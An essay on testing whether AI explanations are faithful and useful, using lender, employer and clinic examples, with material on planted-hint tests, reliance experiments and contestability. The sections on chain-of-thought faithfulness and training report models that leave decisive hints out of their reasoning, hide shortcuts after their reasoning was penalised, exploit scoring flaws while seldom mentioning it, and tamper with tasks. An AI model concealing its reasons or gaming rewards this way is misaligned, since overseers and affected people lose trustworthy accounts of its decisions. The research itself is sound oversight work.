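Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that planted-hint tests confuse incomplete reasoning with unfaithful reasoning. A model's computation is spread over a huge number of operations, so any short account must leave things out. They tested three small models and found that at least 80% of the switched answers came with reasoning that omitted the hint. They then ran other tests on those cases.

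In one test, researchers replaced all of the reasoning with three dots. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% for one combination of model and hint. In a test on two larger models, the figure reached 72%. The reasoning had therefore affected many answers even though it never mentioned the hint.

They also measured how much of a hint's effect passed through the reasoning. The following invented figures apply their method to a loan file, where the hint is a note saying that a senior officer favours refusal:

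| File the model receives | Reasoning the model receives | Probability of "decline" |
|---|---|---|
| Without the note | Written without the note | 0.30 |
| With the note | Written without the note | 0.40 |
| Without the note | Written with the note | 0.65 |

Adding the note while keeping the old reasoning raises the probability by 0.10, which is the direct effect. Keeping the old file but using the reasoning the note produced raises it by 0.35, which is the indirect effect. Most of the note's influence in this example therefore passes through the reasoning, whether or not the reasoning mentions the note. In the real experiments, the professor's opinion had a measurable indirect effect on all three small models. When the hint gave away the answer in a tag, the direct effect was generally larger, which suggests the reasoning was closer to an after-the-fact rationalisation.

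The argument that reasoning can matter without being complete is convincing, but less reassuring for the refused applicant. He would learn nothing about the senior officer's note even if its whole effect had passed through the text he was reading. An honest letter can omit thousands of minor influences, but if it omits one that changed the outcome, he loses the chance to dispute it.

Zaman and Srivastava also sampled each answer many times. With one model, the chance of getting at least one mention of the professor rose to nearly 90% over 16 attempts. They see this as evidence that short answers had simply left the hint out. But the chance would be about 89% even if each attempt had only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint. For other hints, extra attempts made little difference on the small models.

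Repeated sampling is still an easy way to look for hidden factors. The lender should read the reasoning from all 20 runs of the applicant's file, because even one mention of the postcode would give it a factor to test next. It should not send the applicant the most revealing of the 20 as though it were the reasoning behind the original refusal.

The study is limited because the model that judged whether reasoning mentioned a hint found only 31% of the genuine mentions. However, when the researchers repeated two of their tests on reasoning that contained none of the hint's wording, their conclusions did not change.

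### Is written reasoning an explanation?

Much of this work responds to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025). They acknowledge that written reasoning often improves a model's performance, but argue that it can give a misleading impression of transparency and is "neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability". The planted-hint results show why it may not be sufficient, since a tidy argument can leave out what led the model to its answer. It isn't necessary either, because the lender found the postcode effect by rerunning the file, without reading any reasoning.

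Some newer models describe what influenced their answers more often, but only for some influences. Chua and Evans found that DeepSeek-R1, which its developer trained to reason at length, described the professor's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek's comparable model without that training. But when a user asked "Are you sure?" and the model changed its answer, almost none of the reasoning from any model described the question's influence.

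Another reply, from Baker and colleagues (cited by Young), is that written reasoning can be highly informative for people monitoring a model even if it does not perfectly match the underlying computation. In METR's investigation of OpenAI's agents, for example, the agents' reasoning revealed the mistaken belief behind their tampering.

The two sides are closer than their papers' titles suggest. Zaman and Srivastava do not claim that all written reasoning is faithful, and Barez and colleagues recommend checking it with causal tests instead of discarding it. They differ mainly over how much the planted-hint results prove. For accountability, the value of written reasoning depends on how someone uses it. An auditor looking for problems in a year's loan recommendations can benefit from reasoning that reveals them in some cases. But the refused applicant needs to know why he was refused, and reasoning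 that often omits decisive factors cannot establish that without further tests.

### How training can hide the reasons

When developers train a model with rewards that depend on the wording of its reasoning, the model can learn to write reasoning that looks good. To look for this effect, Chua and Evans asked GPT-4o to score pairs of responses in which a hint had changed the answer. Its scores strongly favoured responses that did not mention the hint. GPT-4o was only a stand-in for a real training system, but the result shows how a preference for confident, tidy answers could discourage models from disclosing what influenced them.

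Google measured the problem in a training run. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe how a penalty for taking shortcuts (ways of getting a high score without properly doing the task) accidentally reached a model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any production model.

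During training, the model's open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, measured by how often related wording appeared. Signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the drop.

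Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. The reasoning remained partly useful, since it still mentioned nearly two-thirds of the shortcuts at the end. But the run shows how a well-meant penalty could damage evidence about lending. If a provider penalised reasoning that mentioned postcodes, the model might stop mentioning them while they continued to affect its recommendations.

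Google cites this result as a reason for not penalising what its models write in their reasoning. But the penalty in this run was accidental, so a provider's policy against such penalties is not enough to show that none were applied. A model rewarded only for its answers may also fail to disclose what drove them. Young notes that when Chen and colleagues' training led a model to exploit flaws in its scoring, the model mentioned this in its reasoning less than 2% of the time.

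### Raw reasoning and summaries

A provider may pass on the full reasoning, a summary or only the final answer, and these can differ greatly in how much they reveal. Young searched for words related to the hints and found them in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Some omissions are unsurprising because final answers are short, but an auditor who saw only that model's final answers would have missed nearly all the evidence of the hints.

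If the lender receives a summary, a planted-hint test measures the reasoning and the summary together. When the hint is missing, the lender cannot tell whether the model left it out or the summary did. It should still test the summary, because that is the text its officers and auditors will read, and ask the provider to run the same test on the full reasoning. Before relying on either, it should ask the provider:

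- Did any reward or penalty depend on the wording of the reasoning, and how did the provider check for accidents?
- Did training include planted hints or similar exercises, and of what kinds?
- Does the customer receive the full reasoning, a summary or neither?
- How well can the model control what appears in its reasoning when someone instructs it to?

The last question comes from work on CoTControl, a test of how well models can control their written reasoning. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro was unusually good at this, which nobody knew when Google released it because the test did not yet exist. This ability does not show that a model hides anything, but it weakens the assumption that it couldn't.

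The amount of reasoning is often a setting too. Google Cloud's documentation lists low, medium and high levels for Gemini 3.1 Pro, with high as the default. If the clinic uses the low setting to save time, results from a test at the high setting may not apply to the reasoning its nurses see.

### Training models to be consistent

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, proposed in August that developers train models for self-consistency, which includes matching their behaviour to their own descriptions of it. For written reasoning, the training software would take a factor that the reasoning calls decisive, change it in the input and run the model again. A score, φ, is 0 if the new answer fits the reasoning and −1 if it doesn't. Training would then maximise:

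usual training objective + λ × average φ

The weight λ sets how much consistency counts in training relative to everything else. If the lender's model wrote that the missed payments were decisive, removing them should make it much less likely to recommend refusal. If it still recommended refusal, the training would push it towards reasoning and recommendations that agree.

This could reduce false claims, but it would do less to prevent omissions. If the reasoning never mentions the postcode, the software may not vary it, and the model can get a perfect score even though the postcode still affects its answer. Developers would also need to vary factors that the reasoning leaves out.

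Pres and colleagues acknowledge that a model could also score well without being useful. For example, a lender's model that answered "refer" to every application would never contradict itself. They suggest combining consistency with the usual rewards for helpful answers and accept that it may reduce accuracy somewhat. They also cite an experiment in which consistency training made models more likely to agree with users, a tendency that some planted hints exploit.

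Another risk is that models are trained on the test itself. Zaman and Srivastava raise this doubt about earlier work that taught models to disclose when they exploited a flaw in their scoring, because the final tests closely resembled the training examples. Hase and Potts's training likewise helped far more with planted cues than with general variations of the questions.

An evaluator should therefore keep some hints private and make them unlike the published ones. The employer could add a recruiter's lukewarm remark to a candidate's file and check whether the remark changes the shortlist without appearing in the reasoning. If the employer reports a failure to the provider, it should write a new hint for the next round, because the provider may train on the old one.

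## Testing explanations with the people who will use them

A planted hint can show whether an explanation is true to the model, but a lender has to test the explanation with loan officers to find out what they will do after reading it. An officer might accept a bad recommendation because the reasons sound careful, or ignore a useful warning because the summary is too long to read in the two minutes she has.

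### Three levels of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) divides evaluations into three levels, according to who takes part and what they do.

At the most demanding level, real users carry out the real task. Loan officers would decide realistic applications with the model's help, and the lender would measure whether explanations led to fewer mistakes. A claim that officers decide better with explanations needs this kind of test. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing the result with how well people do with human-written explanations, such as an experienced officer's notes. If officers have little time, they can do part of the task.

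At the next level, people do a simplified task. Volunteers with no lending experience might choose the clearer of two letters, or predict the model's output from its explanation. This costs less and is enough to answer general questions, such as whether readers can follow a letter in one minute.

At the last level, which involves no people, software calculates a score as a proxy for an explanation's quality, as in the prediction tests that used a language model as the predictor. Such a score is enough to rule out poor methods early or to compare versions of a method that has already worked with people. It may also be the only ethical option, since the lender shouldn't send false explanations to real applicants to test whether they notice.

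A good result at one level may not hold at another, and Doshi-Velez and Kim treat the links between levels as an open problem. They suggest that two tasks may call for similar explanations if the users have similar expertise and time. A test with nurses who have two minutes per letter would then be weak evidence that the explanations would help an auditor who has a whole day.

### Designing a test with loan officers

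Suppose the lender wants to know whether officers should see the model's reasons or only its recommendation. It randomly assigns officers to one version or the other and gives both groups the same past applications.

Test participants should have about as much knowledge of the subject as the explanations' intended readers. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether explanations help people judge a model's answers to problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. They recruited high-school graduates, who could follow an explanation but usually couldn't solve the problem. Without an explanation, participants who said they already knew the answer judged the model correctly 80% of the time, compared with 47% for those who said they couldn't solve the problem. A test with only the lender's most senior officers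 could therefore miss a risk to new ones.

The test cases must include enough wrong recommendations. If the model is right on nearly every case, officers who accept every recommendation will do well and any explanation will look good. The lender can add cases where the model made mistakes, as long as it reports the results for right and wrong recommendations separately. The lender also needs a standard of correctness that doesn't depend on the model.

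The group without explanations shows what the explanations add. Another group can receive text that looks like an explanation but has no useful content. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), a study of AI judges, used generic text and explanations unrelated to the item. In a similar check with clinicians, described in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, researchers shuffled the factors in an explanation without telling the clinicians, so that each factor was shown with the wrong contribution to the recommended dose. If the lender's officers accept as many recommendations with text like this as with real explanations, they probably aren't using the explanations' content.

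The lender should mainly measure what officers do, including which recommendations they accept and how long they take. Ratings can reveal confusing wording, but they are a poor guide to the quality of decisions. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 27 people solved visual puzzles in stages. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer, then stayed about the same when they saw an explanation (48.8%). Their confidence rose only after the explanation.

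Paying participants for correct decisions gives them a reason to read carefully. Palod and colleagues paid a fixed fee plus 25 cents for each correct judgement.

The three deployers would need different tests:

| | Lender | Employer | Clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | Loan officers with their usual time per file | Recruiters with a realistic pile of CVs | Nurses who sort referral letters |
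| Standard of correctness | The decision senior officers reach under the written policy, without seeing the model's output | No firm standard for the ranking, so the test uses CV summaries with planted factual errors | The priority that two doctors agree on, without seeing the model's label |
| Behaviour to measure | Right and wrong recommendations accepted | Planted errors found | Right and wrong labels confirmed |

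### When accuracy rises but users catch fewer errors

Appropriate reliance means accepting the model's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. These are separate abilities, and an explanation can improve one while weakening the other. In this invented test, users check 200 yes-or-no answers from the model, of which 160 are right and 40 are wrong.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
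|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, out of 160 | 120 | 152 |
| Wrong answers accepted, out of 40 | 20 | 34 |
| Wrong answers rejected, out of 40 | 20 | 6 |
| Correct decisions, out of 200 | 140 (70%) | 158 (79%) |
| Share of the model's errors caught | 50% | 15% |

There are only two possible answers, so rejecting the wrong one leaves the right one. Accuracy is therefore the number of right answers accepted plus the number of wrong answers rejected, divided by 200.

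With explanations, users accept 32 more right answers and 14 more wrong ones, so they make 18 fewer mistakes overall. But they accept 93% of the model's answers. If they had accepted every answer without reading it, they would have been right 80% of the time, slightly more than the 79% with explanations.

The gain in accuracy also depends on how good the model is. If the model is right on a share p of cases, and users keep behaving as they did in the test, explanations change accuracy by:

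0.20 × p − 0.35 × (1 − p)

The first term is the gain from accepting more correct answers, and the second is the loss from catching fewer errors. The result is positive only if the model is right more than about 64% of the time. If the model is right half the time, the same explanations would lower accuracy from 62.5% to 55%.

The results of an accountability test must include both accuracy and the share of the model's errors that officers catch, because either figure alone can hide a failure. Accuracy matters to every loan applicant, and 18 fewer mistakes is a real benefit. But a lender that reported only the rise to 79% would conceal that its officers now miss 34 of the model's 40 errors. The people harmed by those errors are the ones who most need the review. Reporting only the share of errors caught would also mislead, because an officer who rejected every recommendation would catch all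 the errors and still be wrong in 80% of cases.

Accepting 93% of recommendations could also weaken the lender's legal claim that its officers make the decisions.

### What experiments found about right and wrong answers

Several experiments measured both kinds of reliance. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 American adults eight difficult factual questions, each with an answer from an invented model called Theta. Half the answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

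Palod and colleagues assigned 25 people to each of five groups and gave everyone eight exam problems, again with half the model's answers wrong. One group saw only the answer. Each of the other four also saw one addition, which was either the model's full reasoning, a summary of it, an explanation arguing that the answer was right, or arguments for and against the answer.

Cohen and colleagues gave 80 people ten logic questions from the American law-school admission test. ChatGPT-5 answered six of them correctly. The table includes the group that saw only the model's answer and the group that also saw its explanation.

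| Experiment | What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Answer only | 67% | 22% |
| | Answer and explanation | 78% | 17% |
| | Answer and sources | 73% | 32% |
| | Answer, explanation and sources | 80% | 23% |
| Palod and colleagues | Answer only | 60% | 46% |
| | Answer and full reasoning | 75% | 46% |
| | Answer and summary of reasoning | 66% | 49% |
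| | Answer and one-sided explanation | 74% | 42% |
| | Answer and arguments for and against | 68% | 53% |
| Cohen and colleagues | Answer only | 63% | 28% |
| | Answer and explanation | 89% | 48% |

In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, as in the invented example but to a lesser degree. Sources raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones. Participants caught a low share of errors partly because of the questions used. The researchers picked ones that fewer than half the people in a pilot had answered correctly, and participants found the wrong answers more believable than the right ones.

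The sources were real and mostly accurate, which deployers can't always assume. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. When the model was wrong, participants who opened a source reached the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. However, people who open sources may also be more careful in general.

Contradictions in the explanations also helped participants notice wrong answers. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants caught 30.3% of the errors when the explanation was contradictory and 16.7% when it was consistent. A lender that has a second model polish its summaries could therefore remove contradictions that would help its officers notice errors.

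Palod and colleagues conclude that written reasoning persuades people without informing them. Their figures support this better for one-sided explanations than for the full reasoning. People who saw the full reasoning accepted many more right answers and caught the same share of errors. People caught the largest share of errors when they saw arguments for and against the answer. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the seven-point advantage over seeing the answer alone could be due to chance. This format is worth testing on a larger scale, perhaps with the clinic's nurses.

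The logic questions gave the most encouraging result. Participants who saw explanations were right 72.5% of the time, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only the model's answer and 60% for the model alone. They also caught more of the model's errors, even though catching one meant choosing the correct option as well as rejecting the model's. One likely reason is that a logic question contains everything a reader needs to check each step of an explanation.

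In a separate experiment by the same researchers, 100 people solved visual puzzles, and explanations did not improve accuracy. People who read explanations corrected 16.2% of the AI's errors, while those who saw the probability the AI gave each option corrected 37.5%, though the differences between formats fell just short of statistical significance. The two experiments used different models and tasks, so the comparison between them is only suggestive, but it favours explanations that an officer can check, such as "missed payments on 3 and 17 March, second card statement", over a general account of the applicant's reliability.

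### Confidence, length and persuasion

An auditor may want to use an explanation to predict what the model will do in other cases. Hong and Roth tested this with 28 people, who predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions before and after reading its explanations. Their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, but their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some of that increase in confidence may have come from seeing each question a second time.

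The participants' comments help explain the small gain. Explanations helped when they stated a rule that also applied to the follow-up question, but a memorable, irrelevant detail could mislead participants. For example, one explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, which led a participant to wrongly predict the model's answer about police officers.

Longer explanations can also increase confidence without improving judgement. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which 301 people rated how likely a model's answer was to be right. With ordinary explanations, participants rated a right answer above a wrong one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' own internal probabilities were higher for the right answer 75 to 78% of the time, so they contained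 useful information about reliability that the explanations did not convey.

The researchers then varied the length and wording of the explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident, but those who read them scored 0.54, no better than the 0.57 of people who saw only a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]". Matching the wording to the model's internal probability helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. It did not make their own answers more accurate, probably because they knew too little about the subjects to replace an answer they doubted.

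A loan officer is in a better position because she can reopen the file. Telling her that the model recommended refusal in only 14 of 20 runs would warn her that the recommendation was unstable.

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict whether someone earned above a threshold or whether a student would pass a course. Participants saw the person's details and GPT-4o's prediction, either alone or with a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation.

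None of the explanations significantly changed accuracy. People followed the model significantly more often with neutral explanations than with the prediction alone. Further analysis suggested that reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones, which would explain why accuracy didn't improve. Extreme persuasion didn't increase reliance further, and it made people slower. A lender therefore can't prevent added reliance on wrong predictions just by keeping its model's tone neutral.

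Readers may also misunderstand what kind of explanation they have received. In a smaller study by Kim and colleagues, 16 people used ChatGPT while thinking aloud, and nine took its responses to show, at least partly, how it had reached its answers. Palod and colleagues cite earlier research in which people rated responses as equally trustworthy whether the explanations were genuine or unfaithful.

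### Tests with radiologists

Clinicians can draw on more knowledge than most volunteers when they challenge a model. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases each, with scans and short descriptions. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

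Radiologists were most accurate when the model gave step-by-step reasoning. Their accuracy was 12.2 percentage points higher than without AI and 7.2 points higher than with the plain diagnosis. The researchers conclude that explaining the reasoning helps doctors find and correct the model's errors, but their data on wrong diagnoses don't clearly support this. Radiologists followed 30.4% of the wrong diagnoses that came with step-by-step reasoning, and between 25.0% and 30.6% of the wrong plain diagnoses.

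Some of the improvement probably came from better advice. GPT-4 was right on 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and on 75% when it gave a plain diagnosis. When the researchers kept only the cases where the advice was right in every format or wrong in every format, the benefit of step-by-step reasoning was no longer significant. But this analysis used fewer cases, and the benefit remained in another analysis that adjusted for the quality of the advice.

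The ranked list had the worst effect on errors. When its first diagnosis was wrong, radiologists followed it 63.3% of the time if the reasons were correct and 80.0% if they weren't. Showing alternatives is not enough to make people question the model's first choice, so the clinic should test a list before giving it to nurses.

Experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists,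 the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

An accurate model could create the same kind of trust in ordinary work. The clinic's test should therefore include long runs of correct labels before some of the errors, because nurses who know that half the labels are wrong will be unusually alert.

### When explanations lead to fewer appeals

The person a decision affects, by contrast, must choose whether to accept or challenge it. On 10 November 2026, University College Dublin's business school and Trinity College Dublin announced a study of this choice in a ResponseSource press release, *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*. The researchers asked 859 British adults to imagine that a court had used AI to help reach a decision against them. One group learned how the AI worked, another learned how it had reached its recommendation, and a third received no explanation.

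On a seven-point scale, confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 without an explanation to 4.22 with one. Intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 among people who learned how the AI worked, and to 4.33 among those who learned how it had reached its recommendation. The researchers attribute much of the increase in trust to participants' feeling that the court had treated them with respect.

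This can be a good outcome. Suppose the refused applicant learns that the lender's policy excludes anyone with two recent missed payments, and that he missed two. If the policy is lawful and the explanation is true, he can avoid making a hopeless complaint. People also have good reason to value respectful treatment even when they lose.

If people who were wrongly refused also give up, that is a warning sign. The press release doesn't mention any comparison between correct and incorrect decisions, so its figures can't show whether the explanations discouraged only weak appeals. Participants also couldn't check an imagined decision against their own records. Another concern is that a general description of how the AI worked reduced the intention to appeal almost as much as an explanation of the particular recommendation, even though a general description would give someone little to dispute.

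The lender should therefore count complaints from rightly and wrongly refused applicants separately. Suppose 60 of every 100 people in each group would complain if they received no explanation. If explanations reduced this to 30 in both groups, the lender would receive half as many complaints, but 30 more of every 100 wrongly refused applicants would not complain. A better explanation might reduce complaints to 30 among the rightly refused and raise them to 75 among the wrongly refused. The next section covers whether those 75 could show grounds for reversing the decision.

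### Can language models replace the participants?

Tests with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers have tried using language models as simulated participants. Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, repeated one study of explanations, replacing the human participants with seven models, and reproduced most of its conclusions. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) extended the idea to five studies and 14 models. It compared the models' rankings of competing explanations with people's and found that agreement varied by model and task.

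Other comparisons found poor agreement between AI models and people. *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful* (2024) examined explanations that made wrong answers look right. Where it had human ratings, none of the AI raters' scores correlated significantly with them. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) compared 30 people with simulated participants and found that GPT-4o did not accurately reproduce people's behaviour. They present this as a case study, not a general judgement of the method.

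Hong and Roth's results are closer to the lender's problem. Their AI judge made the same yes-or-no prediction as the human participants only about 60% of the time, and chance agreement would be 50%. Explanations raised people's accuracy by only two points, compared with average gains of 15 and 30 points for the AI judges. The AI averages covered more models and questions, but a developer who had tested only with AI would probably have greatly overestimated how useful the explanations were to people.

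A simulated loan officer can be a poor stand-in for a real one because it doesn't get tired or run out of time, and it may know things that a real officer doesn't. It may also work out the answer without using the explanation, a problem that *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) identifies in AI predictors. More capable models won't necessarily make better stand-ins, because the lender needs them to make the same mistakes that real officers make.

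*Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024) argues that models can complement human participants but cannot replace them. One sensible use of models is to improve a study before people take part. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) describes reading simulated participants' reasoning to check whether people from different demographic groups would understand a question as the researchers intended. The lender could use this method to find an ambiguous sentence in its letter before showing it to anyone.

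The lender still needs to test its own officers to get evidence about reliance. If it later wants to test small changes on simulated officers, it should first check that the simulation reproduces the real officers' results, including the share of wrong recommendations they accept. It should repeat that check whenever it changes the model that simulates the officers or the kind of explanation they read.

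## Testing whether the explanation lets someone challenge the decision

Contestability is the affected person's ability to show that a decision was wrong and have it reversed. To do this, a wrongly refused loan applicant needs evidence to put to the lender. If the refusal letter says that another 100 euros of monthly income would have secured the loan, it gives him recourse, which is advice on what a person could change to get a different decision next time. He still has no argument against this refusal.

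Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, point out that recourse assumes the refusal was right and tells the applicant how to qualify, while contestability starts from the possibility that the lender should have approved him already. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, add that a challenge sets the applicant and the lender against each other. A lender has little reason to hide how applicants can qualify, but it may prefer not to reveal an error that could make it liable.

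Advising an applicant and helping him challenge a decision also require different facts. Useful advice concerns things he can change, such as his debts, while grounds for a challenge often concern things he cannot change, or should not have to, such as his race or postcode. Being told that he would have been approved at another address may therefore give him excellent evidence for a challenge, even though it is poor advice.

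### What makes a refusal wrong

Freiesleben and colleagues judge a decision by the decision-maker's own standards. A lender wants to lend to people who will repay. It cannot observe this in advance, so it estimates each applicant's probability of repaying and approves those above a threshold, τ, which reflects how much risk it accepts. A decision can then be correct in two senses:

- It is normatively correct if it matches the fact the lender cares about, so that the lender approves someone who would repay and refuses someone who would not.
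- It is epistemically correct if it matches what the person's true features justify. The lender should approve if p(x) > τ, where p(x) is the real probability that someone with features x repays.

The actual decision relies on the model's estimate of that probability and on the features in the lender's records, and either can be wrong.

Suppose the lender approves applicants only if their probability of repayment is at least 0.80, and 85% of people in the applicant's circumstances repay. The model estimates 0.70, so the lender refuses. The refusal is epistemically incorrect, because an accurate estimate of 0.85 would have led to approval under the lender's own rule. If the applicant would have lost his job and defaulted, the refusal was normatively correct but still epistemically incorrect.

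In practice, the lender doesn't know the real probability or whether a refused applicant would have repaid. The clinic knows more, because a later diagnosis often shows whether a referral was urgent. The definitions fit the employer less well, because a place on a shortlist depends on the other candidates and there may be no yes-or-no fact about who deserved one.

The paper ranks four claims that an applicant might establish, from strongest to weakest:

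| Level | What the applicant shows | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision was wrong about whether he would repay | Overlooked facts |
| Epistemic contestability | The decision was wrong about what his features justify | Wrong facts in the file, or equally good models that disagree |
| Somewhere contestability | The model decides wrongly for someone very like him | Counterfactuals or Anchors, combined with common sense |
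| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's probability is wrong for someone very like him | LIME, combined with common sense |

Only normative and epistemic contestability give the lender a reason to overturn this particular refusal.

### Why a strange explanation may not be enough

The paper's example comes from a set of 1,000 German credit records. A model refused an applicant who had asked for 1,344, but would have approved the same person for 1,382. LIME also showed that asking for more money improved this applicant's chances. The refusal looks indefensible, but the reasoning supports less than it seems to:

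1. The two requests are almost identical, so they should get the same decision.
2. The model decides them differently.
3. One of the two decisions must therefore be wrong.
4. Nothing so far shows which one. Perhaps the lender should refuse both requests, and the mistake is the approval at 1,382.

A numerical example adapted from the paper shows how this can happen. Suppose a single number x between 0 and 1 sums up an applicant's finances, and the true probability of repayment equals x. The lender approves anyone above 0.5. Its faulty model estimates the probability as 2x when x is below 0.5, and as 2 − 2x otherwise.

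| x | True probability | Correct decision | Model's estimate | Model's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.20 | Refuse | 0.40 | Refuse |
| 0.26 | 0.26 | Refuse | 0.52 | Approve |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | Approve | 0.80 | Approve |
| 0.65 | 0.65 | Approve | 0.70 | Approve |

An applicant at 0.20 learns that he would have got the loan at 0.26. He has found a real error, but the error is in approving the loan at 0.26, and his own refusal is correct. LIME gives even weaker evidence for challenging a decision. Around 0.60, the model's estimate falls as people's finances improve, which is clearly backwards, yet the model makes the right decision about everyone nearby.

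Anchors, a related method, looks for a few conditions that are enough to determine the model's decision, such as a certain account status and a loan of more than 31 months. An applicant might object that good savings should outweigh those conditions. Even if he is right, he has shown only that the model gets some similar case wrong.

All of this assumes that the common-sense rule is correct, and sometimes it isn't. Applicants aged 17 and 18 may be almost identical, but a lender has good legal reasons to treat them differently.

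The credit example is extreme. The researchers chose the closest counterfactual they could find for any refused applicant, and their model was right in only 68% of test cases, while approving everyone would have been right in about 70%. But their argument is a matter of logic, so it applies to better models too. With a language model, the applicant must also first show that the different answer wasn't just random variation.

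The argument does not cover factors the lender is forbidden to use, because Freiesleben and colleagues set ethical objections aside. Changing the postcode reduced refusals from 14 to 6. If the law or the lender's policy forbids using postcodes, this is a ground for challenging the decision, whether or not the applicant would have repaid.

### Equally good models that disagree

Training a credit model involves arbitrary choices, such as the random seed. Different choices can produce models that perform equally well overall but disagree about individuals, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) found this in medical AI, where small variations in training changed the predictions for individual patients.

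Suppose the lender could just as well have used any of 100 models, of which 65 refuse the applicant and 35 approve him. If he should be approved, 65 models are wrong. If he should be refused, 35 are wrong. A model picked at random therefore has at least a 35% chance of being wrong about him. In general:

chance of error ≥ the smaller of (share that approve, share that refuse)

This minimum can never exceed 50%, so it cannot show by itself that a refusal is more likely wrong than right. Unanimity doesn't prove the refusal right either, because all 100 models could share a mistake. Freiesleben and colleagues include disagreement among the models in the evidence that can justify reversing a decision. But disagreement doesn't show which answer is correct, so it is a better reason for a fresh decision than for automatic approval.

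Evaluators also have to measure how much models disagree about the person concerned. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) found that this disagreement may be far less severe than worst-case analysis suggests, because many different models can still make mostly the same predictions. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) argues that the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to give information about performance for specific individuals, and that measuring predictive multiplicity is a suitable way to do so.

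Applying Freiesleben and colleagues' test to the lender's system goes beyond their paper, which doesn't discuss language models as decision-makers. They require the alternative models to come from the same selection process, which is stricter than requiring similar accuracy. For a language model, the alternatives could be other runs, other prompts or other models.

Repeated runs fit the definition best because the model, instructions and file are the same, and nobody has a reason to prefer one run to another. Six of the applicant's 20 runs avoided refusal, so the minimum chance of error is roughly 30%. But four of those six were referrals to an officer, so the applicant has a stronger case for a new human decision than for a loan.

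Two prompts are equally good if the lender would have been willing to use either after testing both on the same past applications. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, call disagreement between such prompts "prompt multiplicity". On one set of medical questions, changing the prompt's structure barely affected the models' accuracy but changed their answers to more than half the questions. These were older models answering factual quizzes, so the figure is a poor guide to how often prompts would disagree about loans. The lender should choose its set of prompts before looking at the applicant's file, because otherwise the applicant's expert could keep rewriting the prompt until the model approved the application.

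The applicant's wording can also affect the decision. Priest (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, asked models to rewrite consumers' complaints about financial companies in 36 styles without changing the facts. GPT-5-mini's decisions about a monetary remedy differed between two versions of the same complaint 6.3% of the time. For 22.9% of complaints, it awarded money for some versions but not for others. Yet the average differences between groups, such as writers with more or less education, were all within half a percentage point, so an audit of group averages would have missed most of the problem. Some rewrites did alter a fact, but in a smaller check of GPT-4o-mini's decisions, excluding the rewrites flagged for this hardly reduced the disagreement.

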